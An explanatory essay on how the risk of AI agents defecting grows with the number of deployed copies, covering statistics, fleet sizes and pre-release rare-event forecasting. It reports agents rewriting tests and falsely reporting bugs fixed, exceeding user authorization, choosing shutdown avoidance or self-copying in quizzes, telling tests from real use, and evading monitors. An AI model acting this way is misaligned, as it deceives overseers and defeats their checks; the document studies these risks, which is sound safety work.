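# How the risk of AI misbehaviour scales with the number of deployed copies

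## What is counted when risk is said to grow with the number of AI copies?

An AI developer that releases a model runs many copies of it for many people, often several at once for the same person. A tendency to misbehave that hardly matters in one copy may matter a great deal across all of them. How the total risk grows with the number of copies is partly a question of statistics and partly one of engineering. Biologists face a similar question about cancer, since a whale has far more cells than a mouse and any of them could turn cancerous. AI developers already run large numbers of copies and plan to run more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that the company eventually wants to deploy millions of instances at once, on tasks that last weeks.

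### Models, instances and agents

A *model* here means a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training and normally keeps fixed afterwards. To run the model, a computer takes in some text, calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An *instance*, or copy, is one running session of this process, such as a single conversation or assigned task. Besides the weights, the only information an instance has is its context, which consists of the instructions, the user's messages, any files it has opened and whatever it has written so far.

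A million instances are one set of weights run a million times. The developer loads the weights onto many machines, and each machine serves many sessions at once. Sessions differ in their contexts and in the random sampling of their outputs. One instance may be fixing a payment system while another drafts a school newsletter. Instances exchange no information unless somebody has built a channel for it, such as a shared file. But because they share weights, an odd combination of instructions that brings out bad behaviour in one instance will tend to do so in any other that receives it.

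An *agent* is a model that can act. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, defines today's agents as language models with added memory and access to tools, which are functions for reading or changing something outside the model. With the right tool, for example, an agent can send an email that a plain language model could only draft. The line between the two is blurry in practice. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, with Codex, its agent for coding and other office work. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool. Codex users can open several threads, which are largely separate workspaces, each with its own agent. Each thread counts as one instance here.

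A *trajectory* is the full record of one agent's work on one task. It serves as the unit of exposure, much as a flight does in aviation safety. A *fleet* is all the instances of a model, or of closely related models, that run over a stated period.

### Defection, error and misuse

Coding agents go wrong in several ways, only one of which is the subject here. An agent can make an honest error, such as deleting a live database because it mistook it for the test database a programmer had asked it to clear out. Stein notes that agents in real use have deleted live databases by mistake.

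Suppose instead that a user asks the agent for a program to break into a stranger's server, and the agent writes it. This is misuse, because the agent has done what the user wanted and the harmful intent is the user's. Stein's examples include a 2025 cyber-espionage campaign that exploited general-purpose tools for running code.

Now suppose the programmer asks for a bug fix and forbids any change to the tests that check the code. The agent cannot find the bug, so it rewrites the failing test to pass and reports the bug as fixed. This is *defection*, in which an instance knowingly acts against the instructions or limits set by those it works for. To judge whether the instance acted knowingly, an investigator would look for signs in the trajectory that it had registered the rule, such as written reasoning that mentions the ban just before the agent works around it, or a final message that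 hides the change. "Knowingly" here does not imply consciousness.

Published classifications often group these risks differently. Stein puts mistakes together with misalignment (a model pursuing something other than what its developers or users intend) and treats misuse separately. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include both unreliability and loss of control. Such groupings are reasonable because a deleted database looks the same from outside whatever the cause, and the trajectory may not reveal the cause either.

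The distinction between misuse, honest errors and defection matters for questions of scale, though. Misuse depends on how many people with bad intentions have access, which need not grow in proportion to the number of instances. Honest errors do increase with the amount of work, but they are no more likely to happen where nobody is looking. A defecting instance might choose a time when nobody is looking, which makes defection harder to measure in a test and to catch afterwards.

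### Four quantities that go by the name of risk

"The risk goes up with the number of copies" can mean at least four things.

The *per-instance rate* is the average probability that one instance defects in one stated unit of exposure, usually a trajectory. Deploying more copies does not by itself change this rate. Trajectories vary in size, however, and the tasks they cover can grow over time. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. A rate per trajectory measured in January may therefore not apply to trajectories in June. An average rate of one in a million could also mean either a tiny chance of defection in every session, or near-certain defection in one rare kind of session and none in any other.

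The *expected number of incidents* is the incident rate per trajectory times the number of trajectories. It doubles when the fleet doubles, if the rate stays the same, and it is the same whether instances fail separately or all together.

The *probability of at least one incident* depends on whether the copies fail together. It also cannot exceed 1, so once a fleet is nearly certain to produce an incident every day, making it ten times larger can barely raise that probability, though it will produce about ten times as many incidents.

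Estimating the *probability of a catastrophe* also requires specifying what counts as one and how an incident would lead to it. Most defections cause little harm, for example because a reviewer spots a doctored test or because the agent never had a tool that could do serious damage. How this probability changes with the number of copies depends on the safeguards between an incident and a catastrophe, and on whether a single defecting copy is enough to cause one.

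An invented example shows how much the four quantities can differ. Two fleets each run a million trajectories a day. In the first, every trajectory has an independent one-in-a-million chance of defection. In the second, defections occur only on one day in a thousand, when a shared condition, such as a faulty update, makes one trajectory in a thousand defect. Engineers call such a condition a *common cause*.

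| Quantity | Independent failures | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Per-instance rate, averaged over many days | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected incidents per day | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of at least one incident on a given day | about 63% | about 0.1% |
| Probability of a catastrophe that takes 500 defectors on the same day | practically zero | about 0.1% |

The fleets are identical by the first two measures. The common-cause fleet looks hundreds of times safer by the third. Its operator could go a year or two without seeing an incident, but about once every three years, roughly a thousand instances defect on the same day. *Fleet-level risk* means the probability or expected amount of harm from the whole fleet over a stated period, and the term is useful only when the writer specifies which quantity it refers to.

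### Harms that need one defector and harms that need many

The last row of that table matters only for some kinds of harm. A single agent with the right access can wipe a company's records, leak a file of patient data or send away cryptocurrency that nobody can recover. For harms like these, the probability of at least one incident is close to the right measure, once adjusted for how often an incident gets past the safeguards.

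Other harms occur only when many agents act at once. Stein describes "agent bank runs", in which many financial agents withdraw money at the same time and leave banks short of cash, and agents that flood emergency phone lines meant for people. These cases need not involve defection, since each agent may be doing what its owner asked, and Stein says such structural risks remain mostly theoretical. But defection could cause harm in the same way wherever a system can withstand a few bad actors but not hundreds. If copies defect independently, a few at a time, there might never be enough of them at once to make the system fail.

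Shared weights make the second sort of harm harder to dismiss. Stein points out that an alignment failure in a widely used model carries over to every agent that runs on it, so one bad update could cause correlated failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. This is an argument about what could happen, and it doesn't establish how strongly failures are correlated across real instances.

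### How large the fleets are

The largest published figures are counts of people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users as of 29 September 2026. On 3 December, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese item relaying Bloomberg, reported that ChatGPT still had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from over 900 million in February, and that more than 100 million of them were paying. Totals like these go out of date quickly, and when Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that the leading AI systems together had at least 700 million weekly users, ChatGPT alone had already passed that number.

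For defection, the number of people using agents is more relevant than the total number of weekly users, since a weekly user may be someone who only asked for a recipe. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users on 2 June 2026, and Johnston and colleagues found that the number had grown more than fivefold since 1 January. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that by the end of September, Codex and the workplace product ChatGPT Work had over 35 million weekly users combined, and 2.5 million businesses were using OpenAI's products. Codex's growth can't be calculated from the 5 and 35 million figures because the later one includes a second product.

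None of this counts instances. The closest measure is Johnston and colleagues' count of how many agents each person runs at once, based on threads that overlap for more than 30 seconds. In the week before 11 June 2026, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once, while more than 10% of all users ran three or more at some point in a week. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more. The heaviest 1% of OpenAI's staff each averaged about 71 hours or more of agent work a day, equivalent to about three or more agents running around the clock. The median employee's total on 11 June was two and a half hours. The running times leave out batch scripts, where a program starts the agents and no person takes part in the conversation, so they probably exclude some of the work that people watch least. Johnston and colleagues warn that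 counts of users, chats and messages may become less informative as agents spread, and suggest tracking running time and concurrency as well.

There is at least one count of tasks. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories from its internal coding agents over five months. Even 20 million would be more than 100,000 a day from one company's internal use. At an illustrative defection rate of one in a million, 20 million trajectories would produce 20 expected incidents over the period. The 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work must start at least 35 million sessions a week, and surely more, though some will be plain conversation. At the same rate, 35 million sessions a week would produce about five incidents a day.

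As the number of instances has grown, what each one can do has also changed. Stein tracked 177,436 publicly available agent tools and used download counts to estimate their use. Tools that change something in the outside world, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A download does not prove that an agent called the tool, but in a growing share of trajectories the agent probably has tools that would let a defection cause damage.

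### More chances to fail, more watchers

Every trajectory is another chance for something to go wrong, so a failure too rare to notice in testing can happen regularly in use. According to Franzen, Anthropic warns in its filing that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which may make testing before release less reliable.

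More copies can also make misbehaviour easier to catch and correct. The computing power that runs a million workers can run a million monitors, and some instances can check the others. OpenAI's internal monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end and alerts staff to anything suspicious. In its five months of operation, no real conversation reached the highest severity level, according to IT Brief UK. That result fits a very low rate of serious defection, but it would also fit a monitor that misses the worst cases. A large fleet can also expose rare faults. A fault that appears once in a million trajectories will almost certainly not appear in a test of a thousand, but it should appear repeatedly in tens of millions. Because the instances share their weights, a developer who corrects the fault can correct it everywhere at once.

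Both reactions rest on assumptions that counting copies cannot verify. The alarmed reaction assumes that the rate of misbehaviour per copy stays fixed as the number of copies grows, but developers frequently retrain and patch their models, which can raise or lower that rate. The hopeful reaction assumes that monitors will detect what the agents do wrong, but a monitor that runs on the same weights as the agent it checks may share its blind spots.

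## If copies misbehave independently, how fast does the risk add up?

Instances misbehave *independently* if one misbehaving doesn't change the chance that the others will. Real instances share weights and often instructions, so this is unlikely to hold exactly. But assuming independence keeps the arithmetic simple and gives a baseline for judging cases where it doesn't hold.

### When one defector is enough

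Let p be the probability that one instance defects on a given day. The instance gets through the day without defecting with probability 1 − p. Two independent instances both do so with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N instances with probability (1 − p)^N. In all remaining cases at least one defects, so:

P(at least one defection) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p, 1 − p almost equals e^(−p), where e is the constant 2.718…, and this gives a handier version:

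P(at least one defection) ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

If each of N instances has a probability p of defecting on a given day, the expected number of defections a day is Np. The chance of at least one defection that day depends only on this product, so a thousand instances with a rate of one in a thousand are about as likely to produce a defection as a million instances with a rate of one in a million.

The first three columns below assume a misbehaviour rate of one in a million per instance-day (one instance running for one day). The last column gives the rate that would keep the daily chance of any misbehaviour at 1%.

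| Instances | Expected defections a day | Chance of at least one that day | Rate needed for a 1% daily chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 1 in 1 billion |

To keep the daily chance at 1%, Np has to stay at about 0.01, so p has to fall in proportion to 1/N. A developer whose fleet grows from a thousand instances to ten million must make each one ten thousand times less likely to defect to keep the same daily chance. A limit of 1% a day is still not very strict, because over a year it allows between three and four expected defections and a 97% chance of at least one.

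Rates this low are hard to observe before release. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) compares the problem to estimating the accident rate of commercial aircraft.

### When the harm needs ten defectors

Now suppose a bank's staff can reverse up to nine fraudulent transfers a day, so serious harm requires at least ten instances to defect on the same day. With many instances and a small p, the number of defections in a day closely follows a Poisson distribution. Under this distribution, the probability of exactly k defections is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ = Np is the expected number. The chance of serious harm is the sum of these probabilities for k ≥ 10.

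With one defection expected a day, that chance is about 1 in 9 million, or roughly once in 25,000 years. With two expected, it is about 1 in 21,500. With ten, it is 54%, so a fleet ten times larger makes the harm nearly five million times more likely.

The jump is so large because ten unlikely defections have to happen on the same day. While λ is well below 1, the chance of this grows roughly as λ^10, so doubling the fleet multiplies it by about a thousand. The growth levels off only when ten defections a day become common. An operator who has run a million instances for years without such a day has therefore learned very little about the risk of running ten million.

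The defection rate can be higher for harms of this sort. The bank's daily risk stays under 1% as long as the expected number of defections is below about 4.1, which is about 400 times the limit for a harm that needs only one defector. But the permitted rate per instance still falls in proportion to 1/N.

The result in this example depends heavily on the threshold staying at ten while the fleet grew. If the bank had expanded its staff along with its agents, so that harm required a hundred defectors among ten million instances, the chance of harm would be practically zero. If copies defect independently, a harm that requires a fixed share of the fleet to defect becomes less likely as the fleet grows, provided that share is larger than the defection rate.

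The risk also depends on the period over which defections add up. If ten must happen within the same clock hour, the 54% daily chance of reaching ten drops to about 1 in 1.4 billion. If their effects last a week, as they might when agents leak passwords that nobody changes, even the fleet that averages one defection a day has a 17% chance of reaching ten in a given week.

### What counts as one exposure

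A misbehaviour rate of one in a million means little without a unit. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts safety tests on thousands of examples with deployments that might process billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, one defection per million queries is a thousand defections a day. If the rate is instead one defection per million instance-days, where an instance-day is one copy running for one day, a million instances produce one defection a day.

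A risk per day is easy to convert into a risk per task or per action while the work stays the same. If an instance does 50 tasks a day and takes 40 actions in each, a risk of one in a million per day is the same as one in 50 million per task or one in 2 billion per action. When the work changes, the expected number of defections depends on which unit the risk attaches to. Suppose a fleet does a million one-hour tasks a day with one expected defection, and its users then switch to eight-hour tasks, of which it can do 125,000 a day. If the risk attaches to each task, because an agent decides at the start whether to respect a rule, the expected number falls to one every eight days. If the risk attaches to each hour, because every obstacle gives the agent another reason to break the rule, it stays at one a day.

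The closest evidence on which unit fits concerns ordinary task failure, not defection. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed agents' results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, assembled by the research organisation METR. A simple model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, fit the results about as well as METR's own, more complex curve. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks. For a rare event like defection, the same rule means that doubling a task's length roughly doubles the risk.

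Zhao (2026) reports that Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on, but argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the data cannot establish this either. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. The average curve therefore flattens even if the failure rate within every task is constant or rising. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote.

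Aviation regulators set risk limits per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, limits the probability of a failure that would cause multiple deaths to about one in a billion per flight hour. The limit dates from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to faulty systems. They divided that tenth equally among an assumed hundred possible catastrophic failures, which gave each a limit of one in a billion.

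The FAA also defines the same limit in words, as a failure not expected to occur during the entire service life of all airplanes of a type. A limit per hour permits ten times as many accidents when a fleet flies ten times as many hours, whereas the definition in words requires a lower hourly rate as the fleet grows. Keeping the total risk from a growing AI fleet flat would require something closer to the definition in words. A rate per trajectory can also work, but only if whoever reports it also reports how long the trajectories were.

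### Dangerous contexts behind an average

So far every instance has had the same p. In practice, the chance depends heavily on what an instance has in front of it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows a given behaviour when its answer is sampled once. For queries with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is:

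1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If every probability is small, this is close to 1 − e^(−S), where S is their sum. So for a fixed mix of queries, the average rate is enough to estimate the total risk, whether that risk is spread thinly or concentrated in a few queries. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often came from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, but that the total could also be high when no single query was especially dangerous.

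The average defection rate becomes misleading when the mix of sessions changes. Suppose that 1,000 of a fleet's million daily sessions involve an awkward situation, such as a deadline that the agent can meet only by skipping a required approval. One agent in a thousand defects in those sessions and none do in the rest, so the average is one defection per million sessions. If a new group of customers raises the number of awkward sessions to 10,000, expected defections rise from one a day to ten with no change in the model or the size of the fleet. The risk for the bank in the earlier example would rise from 1 in 9 million to 54%.

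There is good evidence that task outcomes cluster by context. METR had agents attempt the same tasks repeatedly, and Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of these sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions and found that the chance of misalignment was 52% if the previous session on the same code repository had some misalignment, and 34% otherwise. Neither result measures defection, because the first is about task success and the second counts misread requests and faulty code as misalignment, as well as broken rules. But both are evidence against assuming the same rate for every session.

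The FAA does not let manufacturers average a failure's risk over the whole flight if the failure can happen only in certain phases. The risk has to meet the limit during those phases. An equivalent rule for agents would set a limit for each kind of risky session, such as those with access to payments, as well as one for the fleet.

### Does the rate stay constant as deployment spreads?

**New tasks.** *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents overstep what their user has allowed. In one of its 286 tasks, the user lets the agent consult a forum about a programming error but not post there, and the agent publishes sensitive code in a reply. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 trajectories. The researchers built the tasks from 44 real cases of overstepping, so this rate is a poor estimate for everyday work. It may also include agents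 that misread their instructions, which is not defection, because the researchers recorded only whether the forbidden action took place. Still, even a few such situations in a fleet's ordinary work can account for most of its expected incidents. At a 19.2% rate, about five trajectories produce one expected incident, as many as a million trajectories at a rate of one in a million.

The rate also varied with the surrounding software. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, overstepped in about 14% of trajectories in two of the *harnesses* (programs that connect a model to its tools) and in 18.9% in the third, so a rate measured in one product may not hold in another that uses the same model. Agents that asked their user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of trajectories, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to worry about moving agents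 into work where nobody is available to answer.

**Longer runs.** Zhao gave two openly available models a task whose steps a program could check, and compared their performance on the same opening steps in a short version and in one twice as long. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps, on average, in the longer version. Zhao estimates that the longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect, though only about half of it on one of the two models. At least for errors, then, a long run can't be treated as several short runs in a row.

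*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong and rarely recovered. The survey also describes how agents that shorten their own records to save space can drop a safety rule given at the start, because the rule isn't relevant to the task until the moment they break it. An agent that has lost the rule breaks it by mistake, so this would raise the number of incidents without raising the rate of defection.

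**Hostile users.** In matched pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions in their environment (17.6%). This is mildly reassuring about attackers, but the planted instructions were fixed in advance, whereas real attackers can watch what fails and try again. Jones and colleagues note that they did not study attackers who adapt this way. An attacker who finds wording that works one time in ten can use it on thousands of instances, and the earlier average would then no longer predict the risk.

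Rates can also fall, as they did in the coding sessions, where misalignment per user message declined significantly between February 2025 and April 2026. But the expected number of defections still rises unless the rate falls fast enough to offset growth in the number of instances. Codex's weekly users more than quintupled in about five months of 2026. If instances grew at the same pace, the rate of defection would have had to fall by over 80% in that time to keep the expected number of defections constant.

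Fluctuations in the misbehaviour rate can also raise the risk of many defections on the same day, even if the rate has no upward or downward trend. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that in ChatGPT traffic, misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than they changed when a new model replaced it, though updates to the system's instructions may explain part of this. Such variation hardly matters for a harm that needs only one defector. If the expected number of defections alternates between 0.5 and 1.5 a day instead of staying at 1, the average daily chance of at least one falls from 63% to 59%, but the chance of at least ten on the same day becomes 18 times higher.

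## Can testing before release reveal failures that appear only at deployment scale?

Suppose a developer runs a model on 1,000 test tasks and finds no defection. If the true defection rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. At any higher rate the chance would be below 5%, so 0.3% is a 95% upper bound on the true rate. More generally, n independent trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

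An upper bound of 0.3% on the defection rate per trajectory is not very reassuring for a large fleet, because at a million trajectories a day it still allows up to 3,000 defections a day. To keep the daily chance of any defection at 1%, a fleet of a million instances needs a defection rate of one in 100 million per instance-day. Supporting a rate that low would take about 300 million instance-days of testing without a defection, which means running the whole fleet for 300 days.

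Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that graders notice every defection. If they miss half of them, the test has to be twice as long. It also assumes that the test tasks come from the same mix as real ones, and that the model behaves the same way on both.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A pass or a fail is a crude measurement. A query that gets a harmless answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth try, and a tester who knows how close each query came to failing has learned more than one who only counts failures. Jones and colleagues, working mostly at Anthropic, built a forecasting method on this idea:

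1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query. A tester can sample many answers and count the bad ones, or compute the exact probability that the model writes one particular harmful sentence, which is much cheaper.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, and every possible score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out S(ψ), the fraction of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line: log S(ψ) = aψ + b.
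4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n. The score there, −(log n + b)/a, is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the line in step 3 nearly straight at high enough scores.

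Suppose the top 1% of test queries reach a probability of one in a million and the top 0.1% reach one in 10,000. For simplicity, the line here goes through only those two points.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability | −log p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 0.0001% | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 0.01% | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 0.2% | 6.1 | −1.81 |
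| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 1.7% | 4.1 | −1.41 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.41 to the score, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. A test that took one answer from each of 1,000 such queries would very probably have found no instance of it.

The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the top 0.1% of queries, which is a single query in a test of 1,000, had reached only 3 in 100,000 instead of 10 in 100,000, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to about 0.3%.

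### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the experiments concerned misuse. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract harmful information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how two Claude models from 2024, and the base models behind them, would respond to between 10,000 and 90,000 queries. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that −log p is log-normal.

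A second set of experiments tested the model's own inclinations. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job such as sales or medical support. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In Jones and colleagues' example, the model chooses between creating new policies, which they count as power-seeking, and analysing existing ones.

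The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
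| Misaligned choices: probability for the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 means a forecast was off by a factor of 50. That is small compared with the range of the true misuse risks, which spanned dozens of powers of ten, and it hardly matters when the risk is one in a trillion trillion. Across the misuse tests, 72% of forecasts for the worst query fell within a factor of ten of the truth, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The straight-line method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

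The small errors for misaligned choices are less impressive than they look. A model that must pick one of two options often gives the bad one a substantial probability, which leaves little room for errors of many powers of ten. When no test prompt had pushed that probability past 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the average error was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline. Picking an answer in a quiz is also quite different from defecting during a real task, and Jones and colleagues say the answers may not reflect behaviour on open-ended prompts.

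The forecasts for the worst query extrapolated by a factor of 900 at most, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that range because the extrapolation is only somewhat longer on logarithmic axes, but their experiments can't confirm this.

### Where the straight line goes wrong

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) split the forecast error into parts. One part is a bias caused by fitting a line to the few highest scores, which makes the forecast too high on average for nearly any realistic test and deployment size. This fits the finding that only 34% of the misuse forecasts were too low. Another part depends on whether the true tail bends away from the line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low.

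The danger arises when a test misses a rare kind of query. Suppose the model often defects on one kind of query, which makes up one in 10,000 of all queries. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of them, while a deployment of a million will include about a hundred. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line fitted to those scores gives no information about the dangerous ones.

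Something like this may be common. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts that users had sent to a chatbot and that a filter had marked as toxic. Its worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. They measured only the probability that a reply opens with a word from a blocklist, so the result is weak evidence about defection. Still, it means we can't assume that the method usually overestimates the risk.

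Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast comes true. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and the training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. In a version without safeguards, the forecast improved partly because the model got worse, with the highest leak probability rising from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore ignores any update that would raise a query's risk. They also warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, since a model could learn to leak the password later in its reply. They checked longer replies and found no leaks from the trained models. The largest model they trained had 8 billion weights.

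Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives reasons to doubt that a developer could check in advance whether the tail has the right shape. Zhou scored the toxicity of text from open models and estimated the *tail index*, which describes how slowly values become rarer as they get more extreme. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. The pilot passed a standard test of fit, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models takes about 31,400 prompts for each. A developer with 1,000 test queries therefore cannot verify the forecast's assumption about the tail.

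### Making rare answers common enough to count

Extrapolation starts from elicitation probabilities, which are hard to measure. If a query elicits a bad answer one time in a million, finding one example by sampling takes about a million tries. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by computing the probability of one fixed sentence, but a harmful answer can take many forms.

Testing one answer per request can miss most of the harmful requests that a model will sometimes comply with. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer, but complied at least once with 74% when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

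Researchers can estimate the rate of rare failures with fewer samples by using *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal, sample answers from that version, and weight each answer to correct for the change. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten, and the original would give the same answer one time in 100,000. Each appearance then counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, which is the ratio of the two probabilities. Both can be computed exactly from the models' outputs. In 500 samples the answer should appear about 50 times, giving a weighted average of about one in 100,000. In 500 samples from the original model, it would almost certainly not appear at all.

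With this method, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could greatly change the risk. For the open model Phi-4, rewording one question raised the estimate from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Their direct checks used 10,000 samples per query, too few to confirm the lower figure, but the size of the jump suggests that testing one phrasing of a situation is not enough to judge its risk.

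Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining the model's weights to make a chosen failure more likely. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, theirs doesn't need initial examples of the failure. On events with independently estimated probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times more efficient than direct sampling, counting the retraining. With 128 samples per estimate, the error on average stayed within a factor of about 16 in 95% of runs. However, the models were GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, both tiny by current standards.

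Dorman and Gillman borrow a technique from statistical physics. Their program takes a finished text, cuts it at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result in a way that favours extreme cases. They tested it on a very small model trained on children's stories, using hard-to-read text as a stand-in for failure. With 8 million generated texts, they could study outputs with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion, though nobody can check such an estimate by direct sampling. When Yang and colleagues ran the technique on events whose probabilities they had verified, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000, but they were comparing it with their own method.

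Another approach, which needs fewer samples, measures the failure rate in a series of increasingly safe models. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the predictions of the open model Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy whose refusals have been disabled. They measure how often various blends comply with a harmful request and extend the trend to the original model. The method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling to identify requests that the original model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. They warn that the trend is empirical and may not hold elsewhere. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses how to choose which prompts to sample further after a quick first pass.

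These methods make it plausible to measure the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to a known query. Applying them to defection is harder because the altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original would occasionally hide a mistake from its user, but the altered version is only more willing to answer harmful requests, the samples may contain no hidden mistakes and the estimate will be too low. The corrections also multiply at every step of the output, as Yang and colleagues point out, so small differences between the two models can make the estimate very unstable over a long trajectory. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a day, whereas Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

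### When deployment differs from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. But Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough.

Developers can bring a pre-release test closer to real use by building it from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which OpenAI's researchers take conversations between users and an existing model, cut them off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is their forecast of the rate in actual use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates.

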